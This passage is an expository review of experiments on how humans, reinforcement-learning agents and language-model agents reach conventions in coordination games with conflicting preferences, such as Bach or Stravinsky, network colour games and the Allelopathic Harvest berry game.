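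Payoffs were again highest with one speaker and lowest with no communication. About 80 per cent of reports were truthful in both the one-way and two-way games. With two speakers, truthful reports let the players coordinate only if the reports differ, in which case they meet at the favourite of the player with more to lose. If both report the same value, they face an ordinary Bach or Stravinsky game and, in equilibrium, fail to meet about half the time. With one speaker, the players can go to the speaker's favourite after a report of 0.65 and to the listener's after a report of 0.9. If everyone told the truth and followed this rule, they would always meet and average about 0.9 each, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 0.67 when both speak.

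A selfish speaker should always report 0.65, so the result depends on people being reluctant to lie. The result is therefore less certain where the stakes are higher or people have learned to expect exaggeration. Cabrales and colleagues also describe related work by Cooper and Brandts (2025), in which a manager could impose a common action. When the people concerned made the decision themselves, they often failed to coordinate, even when they could communicate. Managers could improve coordination, partly because people did not lie to them excessively.

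### When everyone must agree

In a larger group, some people are better placed than others to influence the outcome. Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, put 36 University of Pennsylvania students in a network with about 101 links. Each student chose red or blue and could change colour as often as they liked, but saw only their immediate neighbours' colours. Everyone was paid if all 36 agreed within a minute, and nobody was paid otherwise. Students with a weak preference got $1.25 if the group agreed on their favourite colour and $0.75 if it agreed on the other, while those with a strong preference got $1.50 and $0.50.

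The students reached agreement in 55 of 81 games. In 27 of the games, Kearns and colleagues gave the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected players a different favourite colour from everyone else's. The students agreed in 24 of those games, always on the minority's colour. The majority's colour spread first as people chose what they liked, but the well-connected players then led the others to switch.

The previous section described a central player who wins by reconsidering more slowly than its neighbours. In a survey after the session, 27 of the 36 students reported playing this way, by following their best-connected neighbours, being more stubborn when they had many neighbours themselves, or both. Players who were more stubborn in the opening seconds also tended to earn more (correlation 0.55). But nobody held out indefinitely, and even the highest earner accepted the less preferred colour in 27 of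 the 55 successful games.

Kearns and colleagues suggest that a well-placed minority makes agreement easier as well as winning, but the evidence for easier agreement is much weaker. They point out that players agreed in 24 of the 27 minority games, compared with 31 of the 54 games between two groups of 18. However, half of those 54 games used networks with randomly placed links, while every minority game used networks with a few highly connected players. On that same type of network, the equal groups agreed in 20 of 27 games, and the difference between 20 and 24 could easily be due to chance.

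Links between opposing groups also helped them agree. When most links joined people with different favourite colours, the equal groups agreed in 14 of 18 games, compared with 17 of 36 when the links were balanced or mostly within groups. Students who could see the opposition around them tried their less preferred colour sooner.

Players also agreed most often when one side had a strong preference and the other a weak one. They did so in 22 of 27 games, compared with 19 when both preferences were weak and 14 when both were strong. The side with the stronger preference won 18 of those 22 games. Some of the 22 had a well-connected minority, though, so position in the network may account for some of the wins.

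### When partial agreement pays

In most real groups, one holdout doesn't prevent everyone else from benefiting. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2019), Broere, Buskens and colleagues paid players for each network neighbour who chose the same colour as they did. They ran 12 sessions of 20 players, with 140 people in Madrid and 100 in Utrecht. Half of the players in each session preferred blue and half yellow, and a match was worth 10 points on a player's preferred colour and 8 on the other. Players used one colour with all their neighbours and played 20 rounds in each of three networks with the same number of links.

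- In a *centralised* network, where a few players had many links, nearly everybody ended up with the same colour.
- In a *clustered* network, where people's neighbours tended to be each other's neighbours, different colours settled in different parts.
- In a *random* network, six of the 12 sessions had not settled by the end. Most players agreed in the ones that had.

In the clustered network, players split by neighbourhood rather than by preference. Broere and colleagues had placed people at random, so each cluster contained players with both preferences, and some chose the colour their neighbours chose instead of the one they preferred. They describe the typical result as about half blue and half yellow, but the average variance they report, 0.183, is closer to that of a split of three quarters to one quarter than to the 0.25 an even split would give.

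They had also simulated the same games with agents that gradually shifted towards whatever would have paid best in the previous round. In the centralised network, the simulation correctly predicted the winning colour in 10 of 12 sessions, and people converged on the opposite colour in the other two. The best-connected players usually decide the outcome in this simulation, which agrees with the minority victories in Pennsylvania. In the random network, the simulation correctly predicted only 59 per cent of the choices in the last five rounds, little better than guessing.

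Across all three networks, each additional neighbour raised the odds that a person would play their favourite by about 13 per cent. Having an even number of neighbours also raised these odds. A player with two neighbours needs only one of them to choose the player's favourite for it to be the better choice, while a player with three needs two.

People might avoid the problem by using one convention with some partners and another with others. In *Partner-specific behavior in social networks*, van Gerwen and Buskens (2018) let subjects invest in the ability to do this. Whether it helped them coordinate depended on how preferences were distributed across the network. Subjects seemed unable to tell when it would make coordination worse, and invested in it even then.

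### Choosing whom to deal with

In *Integration and Diversity*, Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (2019) gave people another way to deal with their conflicting preferences by letting them choose whom to link with. At the University of Valencia, groups of 15 played for 20 rounds, with 8 players preferring one action and 7 the other. A player who chose their preferred action got 4 points, plus 4 for every linked player who chose the same action. For the other action, both amounts were 2 points.

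If all players are linked and agree on the majority's favourite, each majority member gets 15 × 4 = 60 points and each minority member gets 15 × 2 = 30. If each group keeps to its own favourite, majority members get 32 points each and minority members get 28. Everyone does better by agreeing, but each minority member gains only 2 points, while each majority member gains 28.

When Goyal and colleagues linked every player to every other, five of six groups settled on the majority's favourite and the sixth split. When players could choose their own links, they formed about 95 of the 105 possible, yet all six groups split. About 90 per cent of the minority chose their own favourite from the start when they could choose their links, compared with about 60 per cent when the links were imposed.

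The minority lost little by refusing to conform. Its members earned about as much on average in the split groups as in the conforming ones, where they took many rounds to adopt the majority's action. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people used links selectively to solve a difficult coordination problem quickly. The researchers tried several standard theories of how players select an equilibrium, but none explained why people behaved differently when links were imposed than when they were chosen. For instance, a dislike of unequal payoffs would favour a split in both cases.

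Goyal and colleagues tested whether a few missing links, rather than the freedom to choose links, had caused the splits. They imposed networks that lacked just seven links between the two sides. Seven of 12 groups split, four agreed on the majority's favourite and one agreed on the minority's. A few missing links may account for part of the effect, but there were too few groups to say how much. In another version, players received a small payment for each link they formed. They formed about 101 of the 105 links, and one group formed all of them in every round, yet all six groups split. That result is hard to explain unless the act of choosing played some role.

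When each link cost something, the groups separated almost completely. They kept about 53 links, nearly all between people with the same preference, and again all six groups split.

This depended on the size of the minority. With 3 players against 12, groups conformed to the majority whether or not players could choose their links. As in the 60/40 town, holding out earns a player more points than giving way only if the minority is large enough. In a full network, holding out in a minority of seven earns 28 points, compared with 18 for giving way alone. In a minority of three, it earns only 12, compared with 26.

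### How much do people lose?

The group experiments gave quite different results, as the table shows.

| Experiment | How often the group agreed | Whose favourite won |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues, two groups of 18 | 31 of 54 games | Varied |
| Kearns and colleagues, well-connected minority | 24 of 27 games | The minority's, every time |
| Broere and colleagues, centralised network | Nearly full agreement in most sessions | As simulated in 10 of 12 sessions |
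| Goyal and colleagues, imposed full network | 5 of 6 groups | The majority's |
| Goyal and colleagues, chosen links | 0 of 6 groups | Neither side's |

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers paid people. A student in Pennsylvania who held out to the end lost the whole payment and cost 35 others theirs, whereas a minority member in Valencia who held out with the rest of the minority got 28 points instead of 30. Groups seem to agree when the people who would have to give way would lose a lot from a split. The loss to the group as a whole matters less.

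The total losses can still be large. In Pennsylvania, 26 of 81 games paid nothing to anyone. In Valencia, a fully linked group earned 690 points a round (8 × 60 + 7 × 30) if it agreed on the majority's favourite and 452 if it split, about a third less. Broere and colleagues' players earned around €9 on average, excluding a €5 participation fee, which was about a sixth less than the €10.80 they would have earned by agreeing fully in every round. Pairs with no hint and no chance to talk did worst. In Isoni and colleagues' experiment, they would have left with nothing 62 per cent of the time.

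The Valencia and Pennsylvania results also differ on how much being in the majority helps, because the networks were different. In Valencia's imposed network, every player had the same number of links, so being in the majority was the only advantage. In Pennsylvania, the minority had far more links per person. A group's size may matter mainly when no player has a better position in the network.

### What short games leave out

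The experimenters created the players' preferences by paying them more for one colour or action. This let them assign preferences at random, which makes causes much easier to identify. But the participants in Utrecht had no history with the colours they were paid to prefer. People who have used a language or a method for years have built up skills in it and perhaps an attachment to it, so giving it up may be a bigger loss than getting 8 points instead of 10.

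These designs also tend to remove the history that conventions normally grow from. Kearns and colleagues used the same 36 students for all 81 games, and expected that after one success with red, everyone might play red in every later game. To prevent this, they scrambled the colours, so that one student's red could be another's blue. Isoni and colleagues gave no feedback between decisions for a similar reason. Lasting groups have precedents to follow, so they may need to succeed only once, whereas these players had to start again each time.

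Anonymous players can't compensate someone for giving way, promise them the next choice or damage their reputation if they refuse. Broere and colleagues mention that some pairs still learn to take turns in repeated games. Partners who expect to meet for years would have more reason to take turns and more ways to arrange it.

The length of a game can also affect the result. In Valencia, minority members who conformed gained 2 points a round once the whole group had settled, but mismatches in the early rounds cancelled out that gain, so over 20 rounds they did no better than those who held out. Over several hundred rounds, the early losses would be small compared with the gain and conforming would earn more than holding out, so a group that split in this experiment might not stay split in a longer game.

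## How do reinforcement-learning agents with different tastes form a convention?

Simulated agents can play millions of rounds, compared with tens for laboratory groups. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from numerical rewards. A *model-free* agent gradually becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than it had learned to expect, and less likely to repeat those that brought less. It doesn't use a model of the game to plan, and it has no explicit beliefs about what other agents want or will do.

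Reinforcement-learning agents can show how little reasoning a convention needs. Lewis and Schelling both explain conventions by what people expect of each other. In 2020, Köster and colleagues asked whether agents with opposed tastes could form a convention through something closer to habit. Their inspiration was David Hume's example of two rowers who come to row in time without promising each other anything.

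### The berry game

In the berry game Allelopathic Harvest, 24 agents move around a grid with 685 plants, 137 in each of five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for eating any other. Its taste never changes. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, and then the map resets.

A plant becomes unripe when an agent eats its berry. While it is unripe, any agent can change its colour with a planting beam. The chance that it ripens at each step rises with the number of plants of its colour, slowly at first and then ever more steeply, so the last plants to join a colour speed up ripening far more than the first. (The formula printed in the appendix gives probabilities above 1, so it presumably contains an error.)

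Each agent sees only a window of 11 by 11 squares. An agent that plants takes on the colour it planted, so its neighbours can see which colour it last supported. Agents also have a second beam, which knocks a rival out of the game for 200 steps.

Köster and colleagues regard the game with two groups and two colours as strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky. Beth and Stan only have to pick a concert, but these agents also have to discover that planting helps and then give up eating time to do it. The agents can therefore fail because they support different colours or because too few of them plant.

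### Separating the two problems

To tell these failures apart, Köster and colleagues varied both the agents' tastes and the colours on the map at the start of each episode.

| Map at the start | Tastes | Harvest | What holds the agents back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Maximal | Nothing |
| All yellow | Four groups of 6 | Maximal | Nothing, but rewards are unequal |
| Five colours, 20% each | All the same | Lower | Free-rider problem |
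| Five colours, 20% each | Four groups of 6 | Lowest | Free-rider and start-up problems |

The third row isolates the *free-rider problem*, in which each agent enjoys a common outcome but leaves the work of producing it to others. All 24 agents want the same colour, yet they stop planting at about 58 per cent of the map. When few berries are ripe, an agent loses little by planting. As more ripen, it gives up more berries for each step it spends planting, while the other 23 agents share the benefit of its work.

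Stopping this early keeps ripening slow. If the ripening curve is roughly cubic, as the printed formula suggests, a colour that covers 58 per cent of the map ripens at only about a fifth of its top speed (0.58³ ≈ 0.2).

The fourth row adds the *start-up problem*, in which nobody invests in a common outcome because too few others have done so yet. The four groups ate less, planted less and attacked each other more than a population that shares one taste. Sociologists usually explain the start-up problem by people's fear of wasting their effort. These agents have no such fear, but the effect is similar. If a red-lover plants red and a green-lover soon turns the plant green, the red-lover gets little reward for planting and learns to do it less.

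### Why do the groups leave a yellow map alone?

The second row of the table shows the most striking result. Eighteen of the 24 agents would get twice as much from each berry if the map were some other colour, and they can replant it. They also have a weapon they can use against the agents that prefer yellow. After some early conflict, however, they learn not to replant anything and stop attacking each other. The population eats as much as one in which every agent prefers yellow.

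Opposed tastes alone evidently do not keep these agents fighting. The same four groups compete on a mixed map, where the common colour is still undecided, but live peacefully on a yellow map, where they inherit one. The outcome on the yellow map is just as unequal as if the yellow-lovers had won a contest.

Köster and colleagues explain why no agent gains by replanting alone. Let *F*(*x*) be the ripening rate of a colour that covers a share *x* of the map, and suppose an agent can turn a share *m* of a yellow map red. The yellow plants then ripen at the rate *F*(1 − *m*) instead of *F*(1), and the red ones at the rate *F*(*m*). If a red berry is worth *t* times as much to this agent as a yellow one, replanting does not pay as long as

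*t* < (*F*(1) − *F*(1 − *m*)) / *F*(*m*).

With a cubic curve and an agent that can recolour a tenth of the map, the right-hand side is 0.271/0.001 = 271, but *t* is only 2 in the simulation. The argument assumes that the agent eats the same share of the red berries as of the yellow ones. But even if it ate every red berry and bore only a twenty-fourth of the loss in yellow ones, red would have to be worth about 11 times as much as yellow.

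The agents could also be peaceful because food is plentiful. Berries on a yellow map ripen as fast as the game allows, so an agent has little to gain from knocking out a rival for the nearest one. Raising the ripening rate on a map of mixed colours would test whether agreement or abundance stops the attacks. If the attacks stopped there too, abundance would be the better explanation.

### How large must a group be?

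If the map starts out mixed, the size of the largest group strongly affects whether one colour spreads. Köster and colleagues gave more and more agents a taste for yellow and divided the rest equally among red, green and blue. In most runs, no colour spread far and the harvest stayed small, but in seven runs yellow spread widely and the harvest was much larger. A large yellow group seemed necessary for this outcome but didn't guarantee it.

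Below a certain group size, the agents contributed almost nothing to the leading colour, and above it they quickly reached the level at which free-riding stops further progress. In a larger group, what each agent plants is more likely to survive and to combine with what others plant, so planting is more likely to bring a reward.

A convention can form without an absolute majority, at least when training continues for longer. In the population with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the 11 red-lovers gradually drew other agents to red. Green and yellow survived for a while as secondary colours, until support for yellow collapsed. The blue-lovers began to plant red, and later the yellow-lovers did too. Total planting fell throughout, which suggests that the agents were undoing less of each other's work. Runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

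The red group probably benefited because its opponents were divided. It was smaller than the other three groups combined but more than twice as large as any one of them. This advantage can't arise in Neary's model, which has only two groups.

As more of the map turned red, planting red became more rewarding for agents in the smaller groups than planting their own colour. They did not work out that red was going to win. It is therefore debatable whether the result is a convention in Lewis's sense, since the agents need not represent any expectations about others. The result fits more easily with Sugden's account, which requires only stable behaviour.

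### Strong tastes and bright colours

A minority can also win if its preference is strong enough. Köster and colleagues set 8 agents against 16. They kept the value of the larger group's favourite colour at 2 and raised the value of the smaller group's favourite from run to run. At very high values, the smaller group shifted the map towards its own colour.

The result agrees with Neary's prediction, but the reason may be different. In Neary's model, a strong preference makes a group's convention harder to dislodge. In reinforcement learning, a larger reward also changes an agent's behaviour more each time the agent receives it, so the 8 agents may have learned planting faster as well as having more to gain from it. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

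In another experiment, each of three eight-agent groups preferred a different colour. In two groups, every member valued its favourite at 3. In the third, the values ranged from 2 to 5, with the same average. The uniform groups generally did better across six runs, which contradicted a prediction from research on collective action that a few enthusiasts would get everyone else started. Köster and colleagues conclude that a group must act alike to reach a critical mass. But values that range from 2 to 5 and average 3 lean towards the low end, so the typical member of the mixed group may have cared less about its colour than members of the other groups did.

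When Köster and colleagues used four equal groups of six and made one colour more than twice as bright as the others, the agents settled on that colour. The networks that process the agents' view add up the light in an image, so a bright berry produces a stronger signal. The bright colour resembles a focal point, but it does not require the reasoning that Schelling describes, because it only has to affect each agent separately in the same way.

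### Weapons and walls

Theorists disagree about whether the power to punish helps groups act together. In this simulation it hindered coordination, since the entropy of the berry colours fell when Köster and colleagues removed the beam that knocks out rivals.

The agents apparently used the beam to compete for food, because nothing in their training linked the beam to planting the wrong colour. They attacked each other more when walls divided the map into four connected quarters, which left them less room to escape and made them compete for local berries. An agent that knocks out any nearby rival punishes useful planters as readily as free-riders.

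Entropy also fell in the control group, whose agents had no favourite colour. They still had to agree on one of five colours, but nobody lost by giving way, and their plants ripened faster. This confirms that much of the difficulty comes from differing tastes.

### Habits that don't switch

People can sometimes change conventions quickly when their circumstances change. Köster and colleagues tested whether their agents could do the same. They trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. For each episode, they filled the 24 places by drawing from these networks at random, with repeats allowed. Networks that preferred red might fill 16 places in one episode and only a few in the next, so a flexible population would settle on whichever colour suited the current mix.

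The agents never learned to adapt to the group they were in. They behaved much like the standard population, whose membership never changes. Köster and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents acted out of habit, since an agent that could reason about the game would adapt.

The test was demanding, though, because nobody told the agents who was playing and each saw only a small part of the map. An agent would have had to infer the mix of players from the colours its neighbours planted and remember it long enough to act. The networks had some memory, and Köster and colleagues point out that such networks can in principle learn to adapt within an episode. More training or a larger network might therefore have produced a different result, even without planning.

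### What can these simulations establish?

The simulations show that agents with opposed tastes can form a convention without reasoning about each other or knowing the rules beforehand. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. Köster and colleagues say they chose the ripening curve partly to entice the agents to converge on one colour. A flatter curve would reward agreement less, and more groups might keep to their own favourite.

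Many comparisons also depend on a few runs, and some curves come from a single run. All the agents used the same learning method and the same small network, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when one group learns faster than another. The models of Bruner and O'Connor suggest that this difference can decide which group gets the outcome it prefers.

Another limitation is that the agents' tastes are fixed. A blue-lover that has eaten red berries for millions of steps still gets a reward of only 1 for each. People often come to like what they are used to, as the subjects in Binmore's experiment did when they called their own group's outcome fair. If the agents' tastes adapted in this way, a convention would probably become more stable over time, and the agents who had preferred a different one would lose less by following it.

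### Joining a convention among strangers

In most of these experiments, the same 24 agents trained together throughout. Conventions among people also have to work for newcomers, so the next step was to test agents with partners they had never met.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) turned the berry game into one of a suite of standard tests. It reduced the game to 16 agents, 348 plants and three colours, and replaced the steep ripening curve with a straight line. A plant ripens three times as fast on a map of a single colour as on the starting map, so agreement still pays. But with a straight line, the right-hand side of the inequality above is exactly 1, so the proof no longer covers an agent whose favourite is worth 2. (A single colour may still be stable, because the harvest depends on the number of plants as well as on how fast each one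 ripens.)

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. The games include several versions of Bach or Stravinsky. Researchers can train their agents on a game for as long as they like before the test mixes them with unfamiliar agents. In *resident mode*, the trained agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar ones. In *visitor mode*, they are in the minority, and many of the scenarios test whether a visitor can detect the majority's conventions and follow them without further training, which is close to the flexibility that the 12 networks lacked.

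A 2023 contest used four of the games, including the berry game with its 16 agents. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, list stubbornness, bargaining, forming coalitions and following conventions among the behaviours it might bring out. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the organisers' best earlier agent across 51 unseen scenarios.

A high score did not necessarily mean that a team's agents were good at following conventions. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, estimated each entry's abilities from its scores and the organisers' labels for what each scenario required. If an entry did badly whenever a scenario called for following a convention, their model gave it a low probability of having that ability. The model rated some lower-scoring entries clearly better at following conventions than some higher-scoring ones. The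 leading entries did especially well in scenarios that needed none of the cooperative abilities in the model. The winning team had written fixed rules for each game by hand.

These estimates are rough because each label shows only whether a scenario requires an ability, and some abilities appear in few scenarios. Tešić and colleagues also left out the labels that were associated with higher scores, because in their model a demand makes a scenario harder. Still, their analysis is a good reason not to treat the contest ranking as a ranking of agents' ability to adapt to other groups' conventions.

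### Learning what the group punishes

In the original simulation, the agents' attacks made agreement harder. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) found a way to make these attacks useful. They used the 16-agent version of the game, in which half the agents preferred red, half preferred green, and none preferred the third colour, blue.

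Each agent trained a *classifier* on a public record of who had been in a position to hit whom, and whether they had done so. The classifier is a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent received a bonus for hitting someone its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for hitting anyone else. It still had to learn from its rewards how to eat, plant and avoid being hit.

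This produced a bandwagon effect. If the agents happened to hit green planters slightly more often than red ones early on, the classifiers learned the pattern and the bonus strengthened it. Across 20 runs, the leading colour came to cover more than half the map on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners, even counting the losses from punishments they received. The total number of hits hardly changed, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they hit. The hits now discouraged free-riding and planting a rival colour, which reduced both the free-rider and the start-up problem.

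The bandwagon paid no attention to whether the colour was any good. Some groups settled on blue. On a blue map, every agent gets 1 per berry, whereas on a red map the red-lovers would get 2 and the green-lovers would still get 1. Half the population would therefore gain from a change to red, and nobody would lose. (The example also refutes a theorem in Köster and colleagues' appendix, that every single-colour map is Pareto optimal if the agents have at least two different favourites. The theorem fails for a colour that nobody prefers.)

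Vinitsky and colleagues built the motive to punish in line with the group into their agents, so the simulation can show the effects of that motive but not its origin. The classifiers also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the agents' early gains soon disappeared if the classifiers kept learning. Agents in that game also did worse when they learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, though still better than ordinary learners. A public record may therefore matter more to these agents than to people, who seem able to settle on a convention from private experience alone.

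### Fast learners and stubborn players

Two studies from 2026 use Bach or Stravinsky itself, with two players. They are easier to interpret than the studies with berries, because neither player has to do any work to support an outcome.

Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, paired two learning methods with different guarantees. A *no-regret* learner does about as well in the long run as it would have done by always playing its best single action. A *no-swap-regret* learner meets a stricter standard, because it also could not have done noticeably better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action.

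The no-regret learner usually got the outcome it preferred. Each player got 1 when both chose its favourite option, 0.1 when both chose the other player's favourite, and nothing when their choices differed. Over 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds, the no-regret learner averaged 0.70 and its opponent 0.36. These averages imply that both players chose the no-regret learner's favourite about 67 per cent of the time and the opponent's about 29 per cent.

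This happened because the no-swap-regret method splits the feedback from each round among several internal learners, one for each action, so with two actions it learns about half as fast at the start. The faster player settles on its preferred action while the slower one is still choosing almost at random, and the slower one then adapts. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to compensate, the averages over 1,000 simulations were 0.53 and 0.55, so the stronger guarantee made almost no difference.

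Learning quickly is also an advantage in Bruner's quite different population model of this game when both sides start out undecided.

Against a player that never adapts, however, a faster learner only gives way sooner. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, included a player that knows the payoffs and assumes the other will always make the best reply to whatever it does. In Bach or Stravinsky, this player always insisted on its favourite outcome, and got it against every learner they tried. When two such players met, both kept insisting and got nothing.

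Waldner and colleagues intended this player as a model of a well-informed human. It models humans poorly in this respect, since people in experiments give way quite often and would hardly keep failing to meet for 50,000 rounds. The result is more useful as a warning about programs with fixed strategies. A programmer who wants an agent to win in Bach or Stravinsky has a reason to make it stubborn, but all the agents lose if every programmer does this.

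They also tested learners that dislike losses, modelled on findings about human psychology. In some one-off games against another learner, these learners gave way about nine times in ten and insisted on their favourite the rest of the time, although the opponent never went along with it. In this game, these learners never did better than a different kind of opponent.

When the learners could remember the last two rounds, some pairs ended up choosing each concert about half the time. They may have learned to take turns or may have been choosing independently at random, and the frequencies alone don't show which. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 that Waldner and colleagues used, taking turns would give each learner an average of 2.5, while random choices would give 1.25 because the two would meet only half the time. The outcome could also depend on which learner was player one, although the game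 treats both positions alike. Even if such learners find a way to share, they may disagree about which way is fair.

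## Do language-model agents reach conventions when preferences conflict?

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no information about the game it plays. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can play from the first round because its prompt contains the rules. After each round, the experimenter adds the result to the prompt and asks for the next choice. The network doesn't change during the game, so the model can adapt to its partner only by using the results in the prompt.

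### A partner that takes turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky with each other and with simple programs. A player got 10 points if both players chose its preferred option, 7 if both chose the other option and 0 if they chose differently. The models, all long since superseded, were GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B.

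People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so one of the programs alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round, so the two met only in the odd-numbered rounds. That is half the time, barely more often than two players who randomise as in the mixed equilibrium (48 per cent). GPT-4 scored 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have scored 85.

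Insisting on the preferred option can be a good strategy against a partner who will eventually give way, but the program playing against GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 kept insisting when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the units of payment and the story around the game. When they changed the payoffs so that the other option was better for GPT-4, it insisted on that one.

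GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was correct from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only observed the same game. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 5. If it insisted on its preferred option until then, it would have scored 71 points and the program 65. The original prompt allowed only a one-token answer, which left GPT-4 no room to reason before choosing. Models that reason at length before answering may not need the instruction to predict first.

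The instruction also helped with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often, earned more, and were more likely to think they were playing with a person.

Akata and colleagues also compared the models across 144 games. GPT-4 achieved 99 per cent of the best possible score in games where both players wanted the same outcome, but only 80 per cent in the family that includes Bach or Stravinsky. This comparison exaggerates GPT-4's weakness in that family, because the best possible score assumes that the other player gives way every time, which can't be true for both players at once. With payoffs of 10 and 7, two players who always took turns getting their preferred outcome would each score only 85 per cent.

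### Personalities and messages

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built a program for running such games in several languages. They used the same payoffs and ten rounds, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. They prompted each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, without revealing its partner's personality. Across this game and the prisoner's dilemma, behaviour varied with the model, the language and the personality.

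Giving agents personalities makes a coordination game harder to interpret. An agent told to be cooperative may take this as a reason to choose the other agent's preferred option. If both agents do so, they fail to coordinate, just as two selfish agents would, and the payoff table no longer fully describes what either is trying to achieve.

The agents in that study couldn't communicate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues let each agent send a message before every choice. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, both since superseded, in English, Arabic and Vietnamese.

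Without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents almost never coordinated at first but reached moderate coordination over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect of messages on the points agents earned was less clear. Llama earned as many points or more with messages in Vietnamese, but often earned slightly more without them in English and Arabic. Buscemi and colleagues ran each setting only ten times and report wide confidence intervals, so the results show that messages didn't reliably help, but not that they do harm.

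Among people, even two-way messages helped somewhat. The agents' messages in the repeated games averaged between about 370 and 710 characters, which was long enough to propose an option. But both agents could speak, and each may have argued for its own favourite. Letting only one of them send a message would test this explanation.

Buscemi and colleagues contrast this result with the prisoner's dilemma, where they say communication consistently helped, though their figures vary by model and language. With communication, Llama cooperated more in Arabic and in most of the English experiments, but less in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally cooperated slightly less in all three languages.

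### Do newer models coordinate better?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two of the games were versions of Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 10 and 7, and differed only in which option favoured which player. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since replaced by newer versions.

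Affonso measured coordination as the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched, which ranged from 62 to 85 per cent across the models. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games varied far more, from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Affonso concludes that models from different developers have become alike in how they coordinate.

The coordination figure is weak evidence about conflicting preferences because it pools six games. Some are stag hunts, where the players agree about the best outcome. Another is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't. Two good players would match half the time in that game, so a model that coordinated perfectly in the other five would score only about 0.92 overall.

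The nine models in Affonso's frontier group never played each other, and they played each fixed strategy only once. The strategies for coordination games were always choosing the first option, always choosing the second, and alternating. Over ten rounds, a player that only copies its partner's previous choice would match each constant strategy at least nine times and the alternating one at most once. It would match in about 0.65 of rounds on average, which is within the reported range, even though it can't take turns. Affonso has published the full data, so further analysis could show whether newer models can follow an alternating partner, which GPT-4 failed to do.

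*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version, a grid-world game called Battle of the Colors, presented to models as images. On its scoring scale, 0 is the return of an agent acting at random and 100 is that of an ideal agent. In a separate test, models had to predict another agent's next action. The table shows some results for this game.

| Model | Correct predictions | Return |
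|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 33.8 |
| o3 | 61.5% | 16.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 50.0% | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 without reasoning | 33.8% | 2.5 |
| Random agent | 26.5% | 0 |

Ten other models had returns of 4 or less. As with GPT-4, predicting another agent's behaviour well did not guarantee good play. o3 predicted slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had half its return. Reasoning before acting seems to have helped Gemini a lot, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 2.5 with reasoning and 1.0 without it.

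Conflicting preferences may not be the cause of a low return in VS-Bench, because the models also had to recognise objects on the screen and plan their movements. Most models also did badly in several games where all players shared the same goal. All fifteen models are from earlier generations, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Populations whose members want the same thing

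Larger groups of language models can reach a convention quickly when no agent prefers one convention over another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain the same number of points if the names match and lose the same number if they don't.

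Ashery and colleagues ran separate populations of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. The standard population had 24 agents, who chose from ten letters and remembered their last five meetings. The agents were not told that they belonged to a population. Each population came to agree on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 population had done so by round 15. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and when choosing from 26 letters.

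These populations had an easier task than GPT-4 did with its alternating partner. Their prompt was also more helpful. It included instructions to think step by step and predict a player's next move as if from outside, similar to the instruction that got GPT-4 to alternate. Conflicting preferences alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies.

Critics have argued that such results could be due to data leakage, since the models' training data may have included the experiment or something like it. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the populations also favoured particular names, even when individual agents started out unbiased. Memory of how naming games usually end could explain why a population agrees, but would less easily explain why it agrees on one arbitrary letter more often than another.

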